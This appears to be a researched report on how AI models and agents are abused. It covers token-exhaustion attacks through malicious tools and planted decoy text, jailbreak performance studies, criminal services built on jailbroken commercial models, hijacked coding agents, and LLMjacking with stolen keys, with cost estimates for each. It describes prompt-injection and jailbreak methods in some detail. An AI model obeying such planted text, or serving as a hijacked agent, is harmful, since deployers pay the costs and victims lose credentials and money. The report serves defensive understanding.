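An agent can get round the limit on a single answer by making many calls. If each call can produce up to M output tokens, k calls can produce up to k · M. The tool attack in the table had a limit of 16,384 tokens per call. Zhou and colleagues compared it with another attack using a budget of six tool calls, which would allow 98,304 tokens. The tool attack averaged between 57,000 and 90,000 tokens across their two benchmarks.

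Zhou and colleagues altered only the text that a tool shows to the agent. The tool still returned the correct result, but only after the agent had made a series of long-winded calls. Output rose by a factor of 66 to 658. The highest figure comes from Mistral Large on a second benchmark, BFCL, where a normal run produced only 87 tokens.

The researchers ran the models on their own machines, so they could also measure denial of service. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560. The attack filled 35% to 74% of the memory that the graphics processors reserve for ongoing conversations, compared with less than 1% normally. Other work on the same machines slowed by about half, or by 65% with Seed. A deployer that hosts its own model could therefore lose much of its capacity even though each affected user still gets a correct answer. The tests used a simulated agent with prepared tool results, and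 each question needed only one tool.

Newer models are also vulnerable, though usually to a lesser degree. In *OverServe*, Yu, Mamo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that business software companies include in subscriptions. The customer pays a flat fee, so the company pays for any extra work. In their scenario, a malicious customer can propose a new tool for the agent, which the company reviews before accepting. Neither the tool nor the customer's request looks harmful by itself, but together they lead the agent to keep checking whether a background process has finished.

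The tests covered Qwen3.8-27B, Nemotron-3-Super, DeepSeek-v4-Flash and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 on selected tasks from several benchmarks. In one task, the agent had to create a channel for a team and post a message. Qwen normally needed 5 tool calls, but under attack it made 200, the maximum allowed. Sonnet 5 went from 5 calls to 26 and then stopped. Across five sets of business tasks, the average increase (a geometric mean) was 19.3 times for Qwen and 4.1 times for Sonnet 5.

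Sonnet 5 also had the largest proportional increase in the study. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, its median number of requests to the apps rose from 29 to 2,722.5, a factor of 93.88. The bill would probably rise by less, because an agent that writes code can make many app requests in one step. In a direct comparison with other attacks, where the agent had at most 40 turns, tool calls rose by a factor of 7 to 10 and tokens by a median factor of 8.7.

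The agent's turn limit determined how severe many of the attacks became. On a text-merging task, Qwen made 51 tool calls in an earlier test with a cap of 50 turns and 101 in a later test with a cap of 100. The attacks differed slightly between the two tests, but in both the agent ran until its software stopped it. When the background process finished normally, the same tool and request caused only about one extra call.

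A visitor to a public chatbot usually cannot add a tool, which matters because, in the same comparison, an attack that only reworded the user's request never doubled the number of tool calls. LoopTrap, a separate technique that interferes with the agent's decision to stop, multiplied that number by 2 to 10, but the reviews caught its tools. The reviews accepted the tools built by Yu and colleagues, and five security scanners flagged none of the 22. The best research detector caught six.

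Attacks in more realistic deployments seem to have smaller effects than the 658-fold figure. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Feng and Wang (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, through a malicious skill, a package of instructions that extends what the agent can do. They used a real provider's service in a setting close to normal use. According to a summary by Zhang, Xia and colleagues, token use rose 6- to 7-fold, and about 9-fold in one failure. Flaws that exhaust resources are nonetheless common in open-source agents. The same summary reports that AgentDoS, an automated testing method, found 36 of them in 16 of 20 agents.

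### Waste in other people's sessions

An attacker can also plant text in a document, such as a product review, so that the chatbot does extra computation whenever a customer's question makes it read that document. Blocking an account or limiting requests from one address doesn't help, because the requests come from genuine customers at a normal rate.

Kumar and colleagues tested planted decoys on reasoning models that answered questions using retrieved text, with up to 200 questions from each of three datasets. The decoys increased reasoning tokens by up to 27 times on FreshQA, which asks about current facts, 46 times on SQuAD, which tests reading comprehension, and 12 times on MuSR, which requires several steps of reasoning. Early tests on coding agents showed increases of up to 12.7 times, and tests with images showed increases of up to 2.7 times.

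These are the highest increases, not averages. The attack aimed to leave the answer unchanged, so a user would mostly notice the longer wait. Prompt-injection guardrails were largely ineffective, as were filtering and paraphrasing the retrieved text.

The cost to the deployer grows with its own traffic. If v sessions a day read the planted text, the extra daily cost is

v · (A − 1) · C_normal.

For example, if a normal answer costs one cent, an amplification of 10 across 1,000 daily sessions adds $90 a day. The attacker does nothing after planting the text, and the cost continues until somebody removes it. The small model used for the parcel question costs a thirtieth of a cent per answer, so the attack would add only about $3 a day, and the delay would probably do more harm than the bill.

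An application's exposure to this attack depends on who can write the text it reads. Chatbots that read customer reviews, like those of some online shops described earlier, are vulnerable. The risk from planted text is much lower for a company that retrieves only pages its own staff wrote, provided nobody else can edit them.

### Which limits apply to which attack

None of the four families needs a jailbreak in the narrow sense, although poisoned documents need a prompt injection and malicious tools often use one. No safety rule forbids a long answer, extra reasoning or another tool call, so safety filters perform badly here. Zhou and colleagues tested two models that screen for harmful content on complete records of their tool attack, and each model flagged fewer than 3% of the records.

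| Attack | Who can launch it | Limit that bounds the cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long outputs | Anyone who can send a message | Output tokens per call | An agent can repeat the call |
| Inflated reasoning | Anyone who can send a message or plant text | Output tokens per call, including hidden reasoning | A tight limit can cut off the real answer |
| Repeated tool calls | Whoever controls a tool, or a customer allowed to add one | Steps, total tokens and time per session | Long legitimate jobs need generous limits |
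| Poisoned documents | Anyone whose text the application retrieves | The same limits in each session, plus total spending | Every affected session belongs to a different, innocent user |

How tight the limits are matters as much as having them. Suppose the kitchenware shop allows its chatbot 30 steps and 4,000 output tokens per step, and keeps every reply in the context. Even without tool results, one session could use 1,785,000 input tokens and 120,000 output tokens. On the small model, without caching, that costs 34 cents, nearly 1,000 times as much as a parcel question. With 5 steps and 1,000 tokens per step, the most expensive session costs about half a cent, 16 times as much as a parcel question. A visitor allowed 50 such sessions a day could cost the shop $17 a day under the loose limits and 28 cents under the tight ones.

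Tight limits suit a support chatbot because it rarely needs more than a few steps. A coding or research agent may need hundreds, so its limits have to be higher, and an attacker can use everything they allow. When Zhou and colleagues limited tokens and tool calls per session, their attack still succeeded against most models, but it could not use more than the limits.

A limit can also turn a denial of wallet into a denial of service. Zhang, Xia and colleagues point out that wasted work can exhaust a session's budget before the agent finishes the user's task. When a poisoned document causes the waste, the person cut off is a genuine customer. If an attacker uses up a cap on the whole application's spending, the chatbot stops working for everyone until the cap resets or the owner raises it.

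## Putting a hijacked model and its tools to work for crime

For criminals who want phishing emails, malicious code or help with a break-in, the usefulness of a jailbreak depends on how capable the model remains afterwards. Attackers who only want to run up a bill don't care what the model writes.

### What a jailbroken model can still do

Prompts that get a model past its safety rules often make its answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Earlier work found that this loss ranged from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on the attack. A provider could therefore hope that a jailbroken model would be of little use to a criminal.

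Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested that hope in May 2026. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced testers who had attacked safeguards in real use, and the rest came from published research. The questions were multiple choice, mainly about biology, and harmless. They stood in for the dangerous questions that many of the jailbreaks were built for. The researchers tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best score, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated

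loss = 1 − (accuracy with the jailbreak / accuracy without it).

The table shows percentage accuracy on three of the five benchmarks, first without a jailbreak and then averaged over the jailbreaks.

| Model | Graduate-level science | Biology knowledge | DNA cloning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6 → 39.1 | 82.2 → 55.1 | 57.6 → 39.7 |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2 → 51.4 | 85.5 → 73.8 | 63.6 → 44.7 |
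| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2 → 56.6 | 86.4 → 77.8 | 66.7 → 48.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3 → 68.5 | 88.5 → 82.4 | 75.8 → 62.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9 → 70.9 | 88.7 → 83.5 | 75.8 → 62.7 |
| Opus 4.6, highest thinking setting | 92.4 → 87.3 | 89.9 → 87.8 | 97.0 → 73.2 |

On the science questions, Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting lost less than 6%. The jailbroken Opus also beat an ordinary Sonnet 4.5 on all five benchmarks. A criminal would therefore do better to jailbreak the strongest model than to use a mid-range one that needs no jailbreak.

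Nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss of 7.7% came from the cloning problems, which are long and take several steps to solve. On the other four benchmarks it never lost more than 6.3%. Jailbreaks that added more text generally caused larger losses. The median jailbreak added 2,226 tokens to a science question, which is longer than the kitchenware shop's entire parcel question. If the criminal is using someone else's chatbot, its deployer pays for the added tokens.

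Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past the filters that Anthropic runs on its strongest models, so the averages include many attacks that would fail in practice. But one automated attack got 92% to 100% of harmful biology requests past the filters, depending on the model, and reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at its highest setting by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that providers should not count on jailbreaks to make a model less dangerous.

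Long tasks are harder to carry out through a jailbreak. In a preliminary experiment, an agent running on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals attempted 30 biology research tasks. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks cut that score by an average of 40%. The same model lost 8% to 15% on the question benchmarks. An attacker has to keep a long task hidden from monitoring at every step, and the agent kept reverting to plain text that a monitor could have read. The researchers expect that attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to agents would lose less performance.

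The study covers one company's models and did not test phishing or malware. Recall of facts declined less than reasoning did, so a jailbroken model can probably still write a good phishing email, but its performance on a long break-in would drop more.

### Criminal services built on other companies' models

Many criminals buy a jailbroken model ready-made. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), short for "malicious LLM applications", was the first systematic study of this trade. The researchers searched 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023 on nine underground marketplaces and forums, and found 14 services for sale. They also collected 198 free ones from two platforms that host LLM applications.

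| Service | Price in 2023 | Model the seller advertised | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadGPT | $120 a month | Censored | OpenAI's GPT-3.5 |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | Jailbroken | GPT-3.5 |
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | Uncensored | Signs of GPT-3.5 |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Uncensored | An older OpenAI model |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Uncensored | An older OpenAI model |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Uncensored | Signs of an older OpenAI model |
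| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Uncensored | Signs of an uncensored version of Llama 2 |
| WormGPT | €109 a month | Not stated | No access after payment |

An uncensored model answers anything, either because its makers never trained it to refuse or because someone removed that training. Five sellers in the table advertised one, but four of them were running, or seemed to be running, an OpenAI model. The 198 free services also relied almost entirely on commercial models, with 180 using OpenAI's and 16 using Anthropic's.

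Poe hosted 125 of the free services and was one of the platforms whose most popular applications Zhang and colleagues later tested. Their creators needed only a jailbreak and a page on a legitimate platform, not a model or server of their own. They protected their instructions no better than many companies do. A simple prompt injection extracted the jailbreaks from 54 of the 55 free services that hid them.

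Some services were useful to their buyers. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote malicious code that compiled and evaded detection by VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. The researchers found that such services cost $5 to $199, compared with $399 from a traditional malware vendor. WormGPT took in more than $28,000 between July and September 2023, but the researchers received nothing when they paid for it, and other buyers reported the same. The researchers also paid for FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT and never received access.

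The models in the table are long obsolete, but sellers still work the same way. The OECD's *Mainstream AI Models Hijacked for Cybercrime via WormGPT Variants* (2025) describes later tools under the WormGPT name that ran on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. In early 2026, Google found that sellers were still passing off jailbroken public models as their own. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* gives the example of Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as custom-built for attacks.

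The most detailed recent account is ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, published in August 2026. ThreatDown is the business arm of the security company Malwarebytes, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026). ThreatDown examined Kriminal, a service on the open web that promises unrestricted answers. Kriminal's sellers had denied on a crime network that it was a jailbreak around someone else's model.

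The researchers read the code that Kriminal's website sends to every visitor's browser and found a list of suppliers, with links to the pages where the operators top up their credit. Grok is the main model. Models from Mistral and Meta handle specialised tasks, and the service offers Claude for long documents, although the code does not show how the operators got access to it. The operators also rent their hosting, web search and payment system. They contribute the website and a block of instructions, added to every request, that tells the model to drop its rules.

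ThreatDown also got the chatbot to name its model and print those instructions, but treats a chatbot's answers about itself as weak evidence. The caution is justified, because the chatbot gave its model as Grok 4 while the code listed versions of Grok 3.

Kriminal subscriptions cost from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or roughly 5 to 6.5 cents a message. A dossier compiled from public information about a target costs another 55 to 90 cents. Customers can also connect their own coding programs to the service, so it works as a relay too. According to its website, Kriminal has more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are true, the average user has sent about eight messages.

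Kriminal's operators seem to pay xAI for computation, so they are not committing inference theft. They could save that money by running the service through a hijacked company chatbot, but evidently prefer a paid account. xAI could close the account, but each supplier sees only its own part of the business. ThreatDown estimates that shutting Kriminal down would take about a dozen separate complaints.

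Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes underground shops, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that resell stolen access to leading models for $0.10 to $25 per million tokens. Some of these models are jailbroken.

### What buyers gain over a free open model

A provider can stop a jailbreak with one update, so some sellers run an open model on their own machines. Help Net Security's *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (2026) covers Luciferus, which its seller advertised in August as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. The seller claims the model is proprietary and has 120 billion parameters. Researchers at the security company Sophos could not verify that and suspect, with low confidence, that Luciferus runs on Alibaba's open Qwen model. They asked the cheapest version, listed at $22 a month on the seller's website, to write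 a simple program for controlling someone else's computer remotely. It wrote one, but Sophos did not run the code.

Some of these services offer very little. The Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University studied the leaked source code of one that used the WormGPT name. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports that the service ran an open Mistral model with a system prompt to act as an AI without restrictions. The model drew its answers from public articles about security. The service advertised port scanning, which looks for open connections on a target's computers, but did not have this feature. Only about 200 of more than 4,000 registered users had paid.

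Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) identifies the model as Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can download for free. Oleg Skulkin of the security company BI.ZONE told the newspaper that most buyers are beginners, who pay to avoid jailbreaking a model or running one themselves. A standard subscription costs $20 to $50 a month, and the most expensive costs $1,000.

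The main advantage of a jailbroken commercial model over an open one is that it is more capable. According to the Russian study, open models match closed ones on hacking and security tasks after 5 to 13 months, so a criminal who jailbreaks a leading model gets abilities that will be free to download within about a year. That lead matters much more for finding unknown software flaws than for writing scam emails. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that criminals mostly use AI to speed up routine work, such as drafting phishing messages, and have been slower than expected to adopt fully autonomous hacking tools.

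### How an agent differs from a chatbot

A chatbot only produces text, so a criminal who gets a phishing email out of one still has to send it from somewhere. An agent can send the email itself, open web pages or run code, all from within the deployer's own systems.

Suppose the kitchenware shop gives its assistant a browser and a program that runs code, so that it can compare suppliers' prices. An attacker who takes control of it gains three things that a text-only chatbot cannot offer:

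- The shop's network address. When the agent opens a web page, the request comes from the shop's server, and a website that blocks known attackers has no reason to block a kitchenware shop.
- The shop's machines. The code runs on computers that the shop pays for, often with a route to its internal systems.
- The shop's accounts. The agent can use any service it is already logged in to, without the attacker ever learning a password.

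Security engineers call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a "confused deputy". The shop's firewall and login checks do little to stop one, because the shop's own software is doing things it has permission to do. Strict instructions may not help much either, since they did little to protect the tools of the website chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tested.

If a deployer leaves an agent's MCP server open to the internet, attackers can call its tools directly, without jailbreaking the model. Cohen and Fogel (2026), in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, recorded 35,000 attack sessions on decoy servers between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign that targeted both exposed models and exposed MCP servers.

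### Attacks that used agents or their tools

Several of the best-documented cases come from the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (September 2026), a report by Google Threat Intelligence Group. The group tracks attackers for Google, which also sells security services.

In one case, an attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to set up a team of agents there. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the agents took thousands of other organisations' credentials in under six hours, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses. To those organisations, the victim would have looked like the attacker. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) adds that the agents fixed their own errors and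 switched between addresses without help. The attacker supplied these agents and did not have to hijack any that belonged to the victim.

Attackers have also used victims' own coding assistants against them. A suspected North Korean group posed as recruiters to break into cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe. According to Help Net Security's report on Google's November findings, the group then changed settings files in the companies' code so that starting Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, downloaded a program that gave the attackers remote access. Claude Code was useful to the attackers because developers trust it, open it often and run it with their own permissions. The model itself seems to have played no part in the download, so better safety training would not have helped.

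In another campaign, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780 put malicious code into public software packages, which developers then installed. SecurityBrief reports that in some cases the malware used configuration files to get AI assistants to run the group's scripts. This let the group run its code during developers' ordinary work. Google expects others to copy the method because the group has published its malware, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*.

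The same group also exploited safety rules without breaking them. It wrote extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons into its malicious code, according to SiliconANGLE, probably so that AI security scanners would refuse to read the file and miss the malware. Stricter safety training makes a model more likely to give the refusal the attacker wants.

In 2025 a North Korean group tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency company into downloading an archive containing malicious code. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) reports that the code ran after the developer opened the archive in a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. The attackers then stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. The case is weak evidence of agent abuse because Google's account does not establish whether the assistant or the developer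 ran the code.

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes an attack through compromised software in which the attackers used language models to search for credentials automatically. A model can recognise a password that a fixed search pattern may miss in an unfamiliar file.

*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) presents research by the security company Symantec on an agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. A language model only produces text, so the mining presumably ran on the machines that the attackers reached, which can be worth taking over for their processors alone.

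MITRE also lists a hijacked agent as a way to direct an operation inside the victim's systems. In the two North Korean cases, the attackers instead installed ordinary remote-access malware, which gives them direct control, whereas an agent might misread or refuse a command.

These cases all involved developers' tools, cloud accounts or exposed servers, and none involved a customer support chatbot. A deployer whose chatbot can only look up orders faces little risk from attacks like these. The risk is greater if the chatbot can also use a browser, run code or access the company's email.

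### An exposed model server behind a hacking tool

An agent that attacks other systems may call its model hundreds of times per target. Google has described the cost of strong models and powerful computers as "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI. Some attackers avoid that cost by taking over a model that somebody else runs, or hardware that can run one. Neither method requires a jailbreak.

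In *LLMjacking evolved*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at Sysdig, documents such a case. On 12 June 2026 an unknown person found an exposed server running Ollama, a popular program for running open models on one's own hardware. Ollama requires no password by default, so anyone who could reach the server could use it. The intruder connected it to a hacking tool and used it for about eight and a half hours that day and another six and a half on 14 June.

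The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could reconstruct how it worked. The tool identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws, wrote and tried attacks, and searched captured files for passwords. The password search ran most often, well over a hundred times. A controlling stage let the model choose each step until it could run commands on the target.

Ordinary hacking software can scan for flaws and replay known attacks. The model added judgement, such as working out what to try next on an unfamiliar web page. The tool's author did not fully trust that judgement. In one version the model could only propose attacks, and conventional code checked whether they had worked. This makes a weak model more useful, because the code can catch its false reports of success. At least three of the models the tool requested were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

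The tool also requested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which Ollama could not have supplied. Clark infers that the tool could work with any model service and that its operator had pointed it at a free one. The intruder therefore had the skill to build the tool and could probably have bought access to a better model. The exposed server gave the intruder unlimited computation, with no bill and no account that a provider could suspend.

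The intruder did not need a jailbreak to get in, but took steps to keep the model compliant. The tool's instructions repeatedly described the work as an authorised security test, and in one of its first attempts the tool requested a version of Llama 3.3 with its refusals removed. The instructions also told the model to treat text from a target as data and never to obey it. This helps protect against prompt injection, since the owner of a website could plant instructions for any agent that attacks it.

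Every target was on a private network. The intruder had set up practice applications, and on the second day used addresses typical of a training site for security testers. Clark accepts that the tool may have a legitimate purpose but points out that using someone else's server without permission is illegal either way. He gives no success rate, so it is unclear how well the tool worked. Researchers have counted about 175,000 Ollama servers open to the internet, so opportunities for this kind of misuse are common.

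Zenity Labs, a security research team, set up decoy model servers, caught someone using one to attack a real target, and blocked the attempt. A summary of its findings, reposted by ThreatCluster (2026), lists three operators between March and May 2026. Two were running autonomous hacking tools, and the third had connected the coding agent Codex and given it a persona meant to suppress refusals.

### UNC6508 and models inside breached clouds

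Attackers can also install their own models and steal only the computing power. In September 2026 Google reported that someone had installed open models inside cloud accounts they had already broken into. Google suspects UNC6508, a group linked to China that spies on academic, medical and military research in North America. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) traces the group's attacks back to 2023. Some of the group's earlier break-ins went unnoticed for more than a year, and in one of them it used an administrator's account to forward selected emails to itself.

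Anyone can download an open model, so the victims supplied only the computers. Free computing power was part of the attraction, but a state-linked group can probably afford to pay for a model, so secrecy likely mattered more. Providers of commercial models watch for misuse and can cut users off, as Google did to another suspected Chinese group that had tried to design an automated hacking tool with Gemini. When the model runs inside the victim's cloud, no model provider sees the requests, and only the victim can notice them. A university that already uses a lot of computing power may easily overlook the extra use.

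Google has not said publicly what the group asked Google's models to do, so it is unclear how much they helped with the spying. They may just have been one more service the group could run on a stolen account. The group has a known interest in AI, since it also steals AI research.

LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, compares the practice to criminals breaking into other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The comparison fits an April 2026 case even better, in which an attacker found an exposed GitHub access token and used it to rent powerful graphics processors at the victim's expense. The victim did not need to run any AI to end up paying for someone else's.

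## How large the damage is

Published losses from stolen AI use run from a fraction of a cent to about $1 million. Most of that range comes down to how fast the attacker sends requests, how much each one costs and how long the attack goes on. If r is the number of requests an hour, c the average cost of a request, and h the number of hours until a spending cap or a person stops the attack, the loss is

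L = r · c · h.

A spending cap limits L to the amount of the cap if the provider enforces it immediately. The formula fits deployers who pay by the token. A company that has a flat-rate plan or runs a model on its own machines mainly loses capacity rather than money.

### One visitor with coding questions

*AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* gives Nik Kale's estimate of the smallest kind of loss. An ordinary customer service exchange uses 200 to 300 tokens, while a request for Python code uses more than 2,000. Kale says such a request costs roughly ten times as much as a normal session.

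The ratio is usually smaller in money, because the application sends its system prompt with every message and the deployer pays for those tokens too. On OpenAI's small 2024 model, a coding question with as much input as the kitchenware shop's parcel question and a 2,000-token answer costs about 0.14 cents, four times as much as the parcel question. Someone who asked the shop's chatbot 20 coding questions a day for a year would cost the shop about $10, or about $520 on a model 50 times as expensive.

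Many such visitors could still take up a large part of the bill. If a fraction f of messages costs m times as much as the others, their share of the bill is

s = f · m / (f · m + 1 − f).

With Kale's ratio of 10, 5% of messages account for 34% of the bill and 8% account for 47%. With a ratio of 4, the shares are 17% and 26%. This fits analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia's claim that 5–8% of traffic can consume a quarter or more of inference spending.

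The size of the bill matters more than the share that comes from misuse. A retailer whose chatbot handles a million messages a day on the small model would pay about $120,000 a year to serve genuine customers. If 5% of the messages were coding questions, they would add about $26,000. On a model 50 times as expensive, those amounts would be $6 million and $1.3 million.

Nobody has measured how much chatbot traffic is off topic. Kale, Gogia and the security consultant Brian Levine all assume about 5%. Nader Henein, an analyst at Gartner, doubts that such use will "break the bank", because most large organisations either have a flat-rate plan or run their models internally. This holds until the extra traffic exceeds the plan's limits or the machines' capacity.

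Low reported losses may understate the real ones. According to Gogia, this kind of misuse appears as a gradual rise in the cost per session, and few companies can tell how much of their spending goes to genuine customer service. A company could lose a few thousand dollars a year this way without finding out.

### 1,300 requests a minute

A script can send far more requests than a curious visitor. At its peak, the April 2026 attack on Vercel's documentation assistant sent 78,000 requests an hour. Each request cost about half a cent, so the loss was about $417 an hour. The whole attack cost less than $5,000, equal to under twelve hours at that rate.

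The bill was small mainly because the attack ended quickly. If the attack had stayed at its peak from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours, the bill would have reached $25,000. Vercel's warning that abuse of an exposed endpoint can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars is plausible for a company where nobody monitors usage over a weekend.

### Nearly $1 million in under eight hours

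Attackers with stolen keys have run up much larger bills. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) covers a report that Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident response team, published on 2 November. One attacker used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours, costing the victim nearly $1 million in tokens. The calls supplied a service that resells model access to underground subscribers.

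The attacker sent about 62,500 requests an hour, fewer than Vercel's assistant received at its peak. But the average request cost almost $2, more than 350 times as much as a request to the assistant and close to what Vercel gives as an extreme case for a single prompt. The loss was about $125,000 an hour.

Two things probably explain the difference. Vercel's assistant ran on a fairly cheap model that visitors could not change, whereas someone with a key can choose the most expensive model the account allows. Customers of a resale service also tend to run coding agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. A deployer's choice of model and its limits on input and output therefore protect it against misuse of its chatbot but not of its key.

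A high request rate alone is a poor measure of the loss. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* describes a May 2026 case from the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling limited the traffic. That rate is about 77 times the peak at Vercel. By Shivam's account, CrowdStrike's case study does not estimate the cost of the burst. The bill would be about $1,000 at half a cent a request and $400,000 at $2.

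Other large losses followed the same route. In cases Unit 42 worked on, attackers fed exposed credentials into a transfer station and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before anyone contained them. Attackers who broke into Railway, a company that hosts other people's apps, ran up $740,000 in charges on stolen AI keys, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Railway is unusual among large victims because it has been publicly named.

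### How attackers keep the bill running

Someone who controls a cloud account can also raise r and lengthen h. One attacker signed victims up to pay-as-you-go agreements, chose premium models, and avoided rate limits by continually creating and deleting service accounts. According to passages of Google's report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*, the attacker also checked the victim's billing page to track the financial impact.

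According to Unit 42, a stolen developer account can be enough for an attacker to create new keys, remove billing limits and switch off usage alerts. Many providers set no token limit by default and bill at the end of a cycle, so the victim may not notice the theft until the invoice arrives.

Companies that don't use AI can be victims too. David (2026), in *LLMjacking*, points out that in several of Google's cases the victim had never turned on the AI service. The attackers turned it on with stolen access keys and ran up the bill within minutes or hours. Such companies have little reason to set an AI budget or watch for AI charges.

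Google, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, said that charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and that the total at some organisations reached $1 million before they revoked access. Some coverage exaggerates the speed. TechRadar writes that costs can reach six digits in six minutes, which would be at least $1 million an hour, or eight times the rate of the attack on the resale service's victim.

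### Small companies with exposed Google keys

The bills that people have described in most detail are smaller, and several began with a key for Google Maps. Websites that show a map commonly include such a key in their public code. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone who runs a website for a family tyre shop in Brazil describes creating a Maps key in 2021 without restricting it to maps. In late 2025 they approved the use of Gemini, Google's language model, for a small internal app, and the old key could then call Gemini as well.

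On 10 June 2026, Google charged the shop's card $7,500 within an hour, and another $6,500 was pending. The shop's usual bill was $44 a month. There were more than 600,000 calls, according to the post, so the cost per call, c, was about 2.3 cents. That is four times the cost per request in the Vercel attack and about a hundredth of the cost per request in Google's largest case.

Spending caps did not always prevent large bills. The Register's *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* describes a customer whose Maps bill had never exceeded $50 a month and who said he had spending caps in place. In March 2026 he received an alert for a $3,000 charge. Five minutes later Google charged another $5,000, and by the time he shut off access the total was $10,138, nearly all of it for generated video and images. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading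 to massive AI bills* (2026) reports that Google's automated systems had raised the spending limit on several customers' accounts to as much as $100,000.

The security company Aikido found that Google keys could keep working for up to 23 minutes after being deleted, according to Enterprise DNA. At the tyre shop's rate of $7,500 an hour, an attack that continued for those 23 minutes would cost almost $2,900, and at $125,000 an hour it would cost about $48,000. Google first closed Aikido's report, calling a fix infeasible, but had reopened it by 22 May 2026.

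Among these small victims, a team of three developers in Mexico received the largest bill. Maruccia reports in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* that they normally paid about $180 a month but were charged $82,314.44 for two days in February. They said paying even a third of it could make them insolvent.

### Ceilings, charges and payments

The best-known daily figures are calculations of what an attack could cost. Sysdig's first estimate, from May 2024, was $46,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) later put the "potential cost" at more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus, then one of the strongest models.

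Sysdig also detected more than 85,000 requests from attackers over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. At that pace, a full day of requests would cost $100,000 if each one cost about 20 cents. On most days the attackers sent only hundreds of requests. At 20 cents each, 500 requests would cost $100, a thousandth of the $100,000 figure.

The table separates calculated costs from actual charges. It includes the estimate for Parea (the question-rewriting tool that HouYi broke into) and the losses Claire Vo reported at ChatPRD.

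| Case | Amount | How the attacker got in | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parea, 2023 | $259 a day | Prompt injection | Calculated ceiling |
| Vercel's assistant, April 2026 | $10,000 a day | Scripted traffic to a public chatbot | Peak rate extended to a full day |
| Sysdig's estimates, 2024 | $46,000 and over $100,000 a day | Stolen cloud credentials | Calculated ceilings |
| ChatPRD, 2025–26 | Tens of thousands over a year | Free trials, promotional codes and relays | Founder's own account of her losses |
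| Brazilian tyre shop, June 2026 | $14,000 | Exposed key | $7,500 charged, $6,500 pending |
| Mexican developers, February 2026 | $82,314 in two days | Stolen key | Bill |
| Railway, 2026 | $740,000 | Stolen keys | Charges |
| Unnamed company, Google's report, 2026 | Nearly $1 million in under eight hours | Stolen keys | Charges |
| Unnamed company, Unit 42 | Nearly $1 million | Exposed credentials | Charges |

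Every charge above $80,000 in the table came through a key or cloud credential, and none required a jailbreak. No deployer has published a bill that it traces to visitors getting a restricted chatbot to do other work. Google's researchers make the same distinction, calling the manipulation of support chatbots to write code "low-level resource theft" and contrasting it with attackers who go directly to the model. Visitors would need to get about 700 million coding answers from the small model to cost a deployer $1 million.

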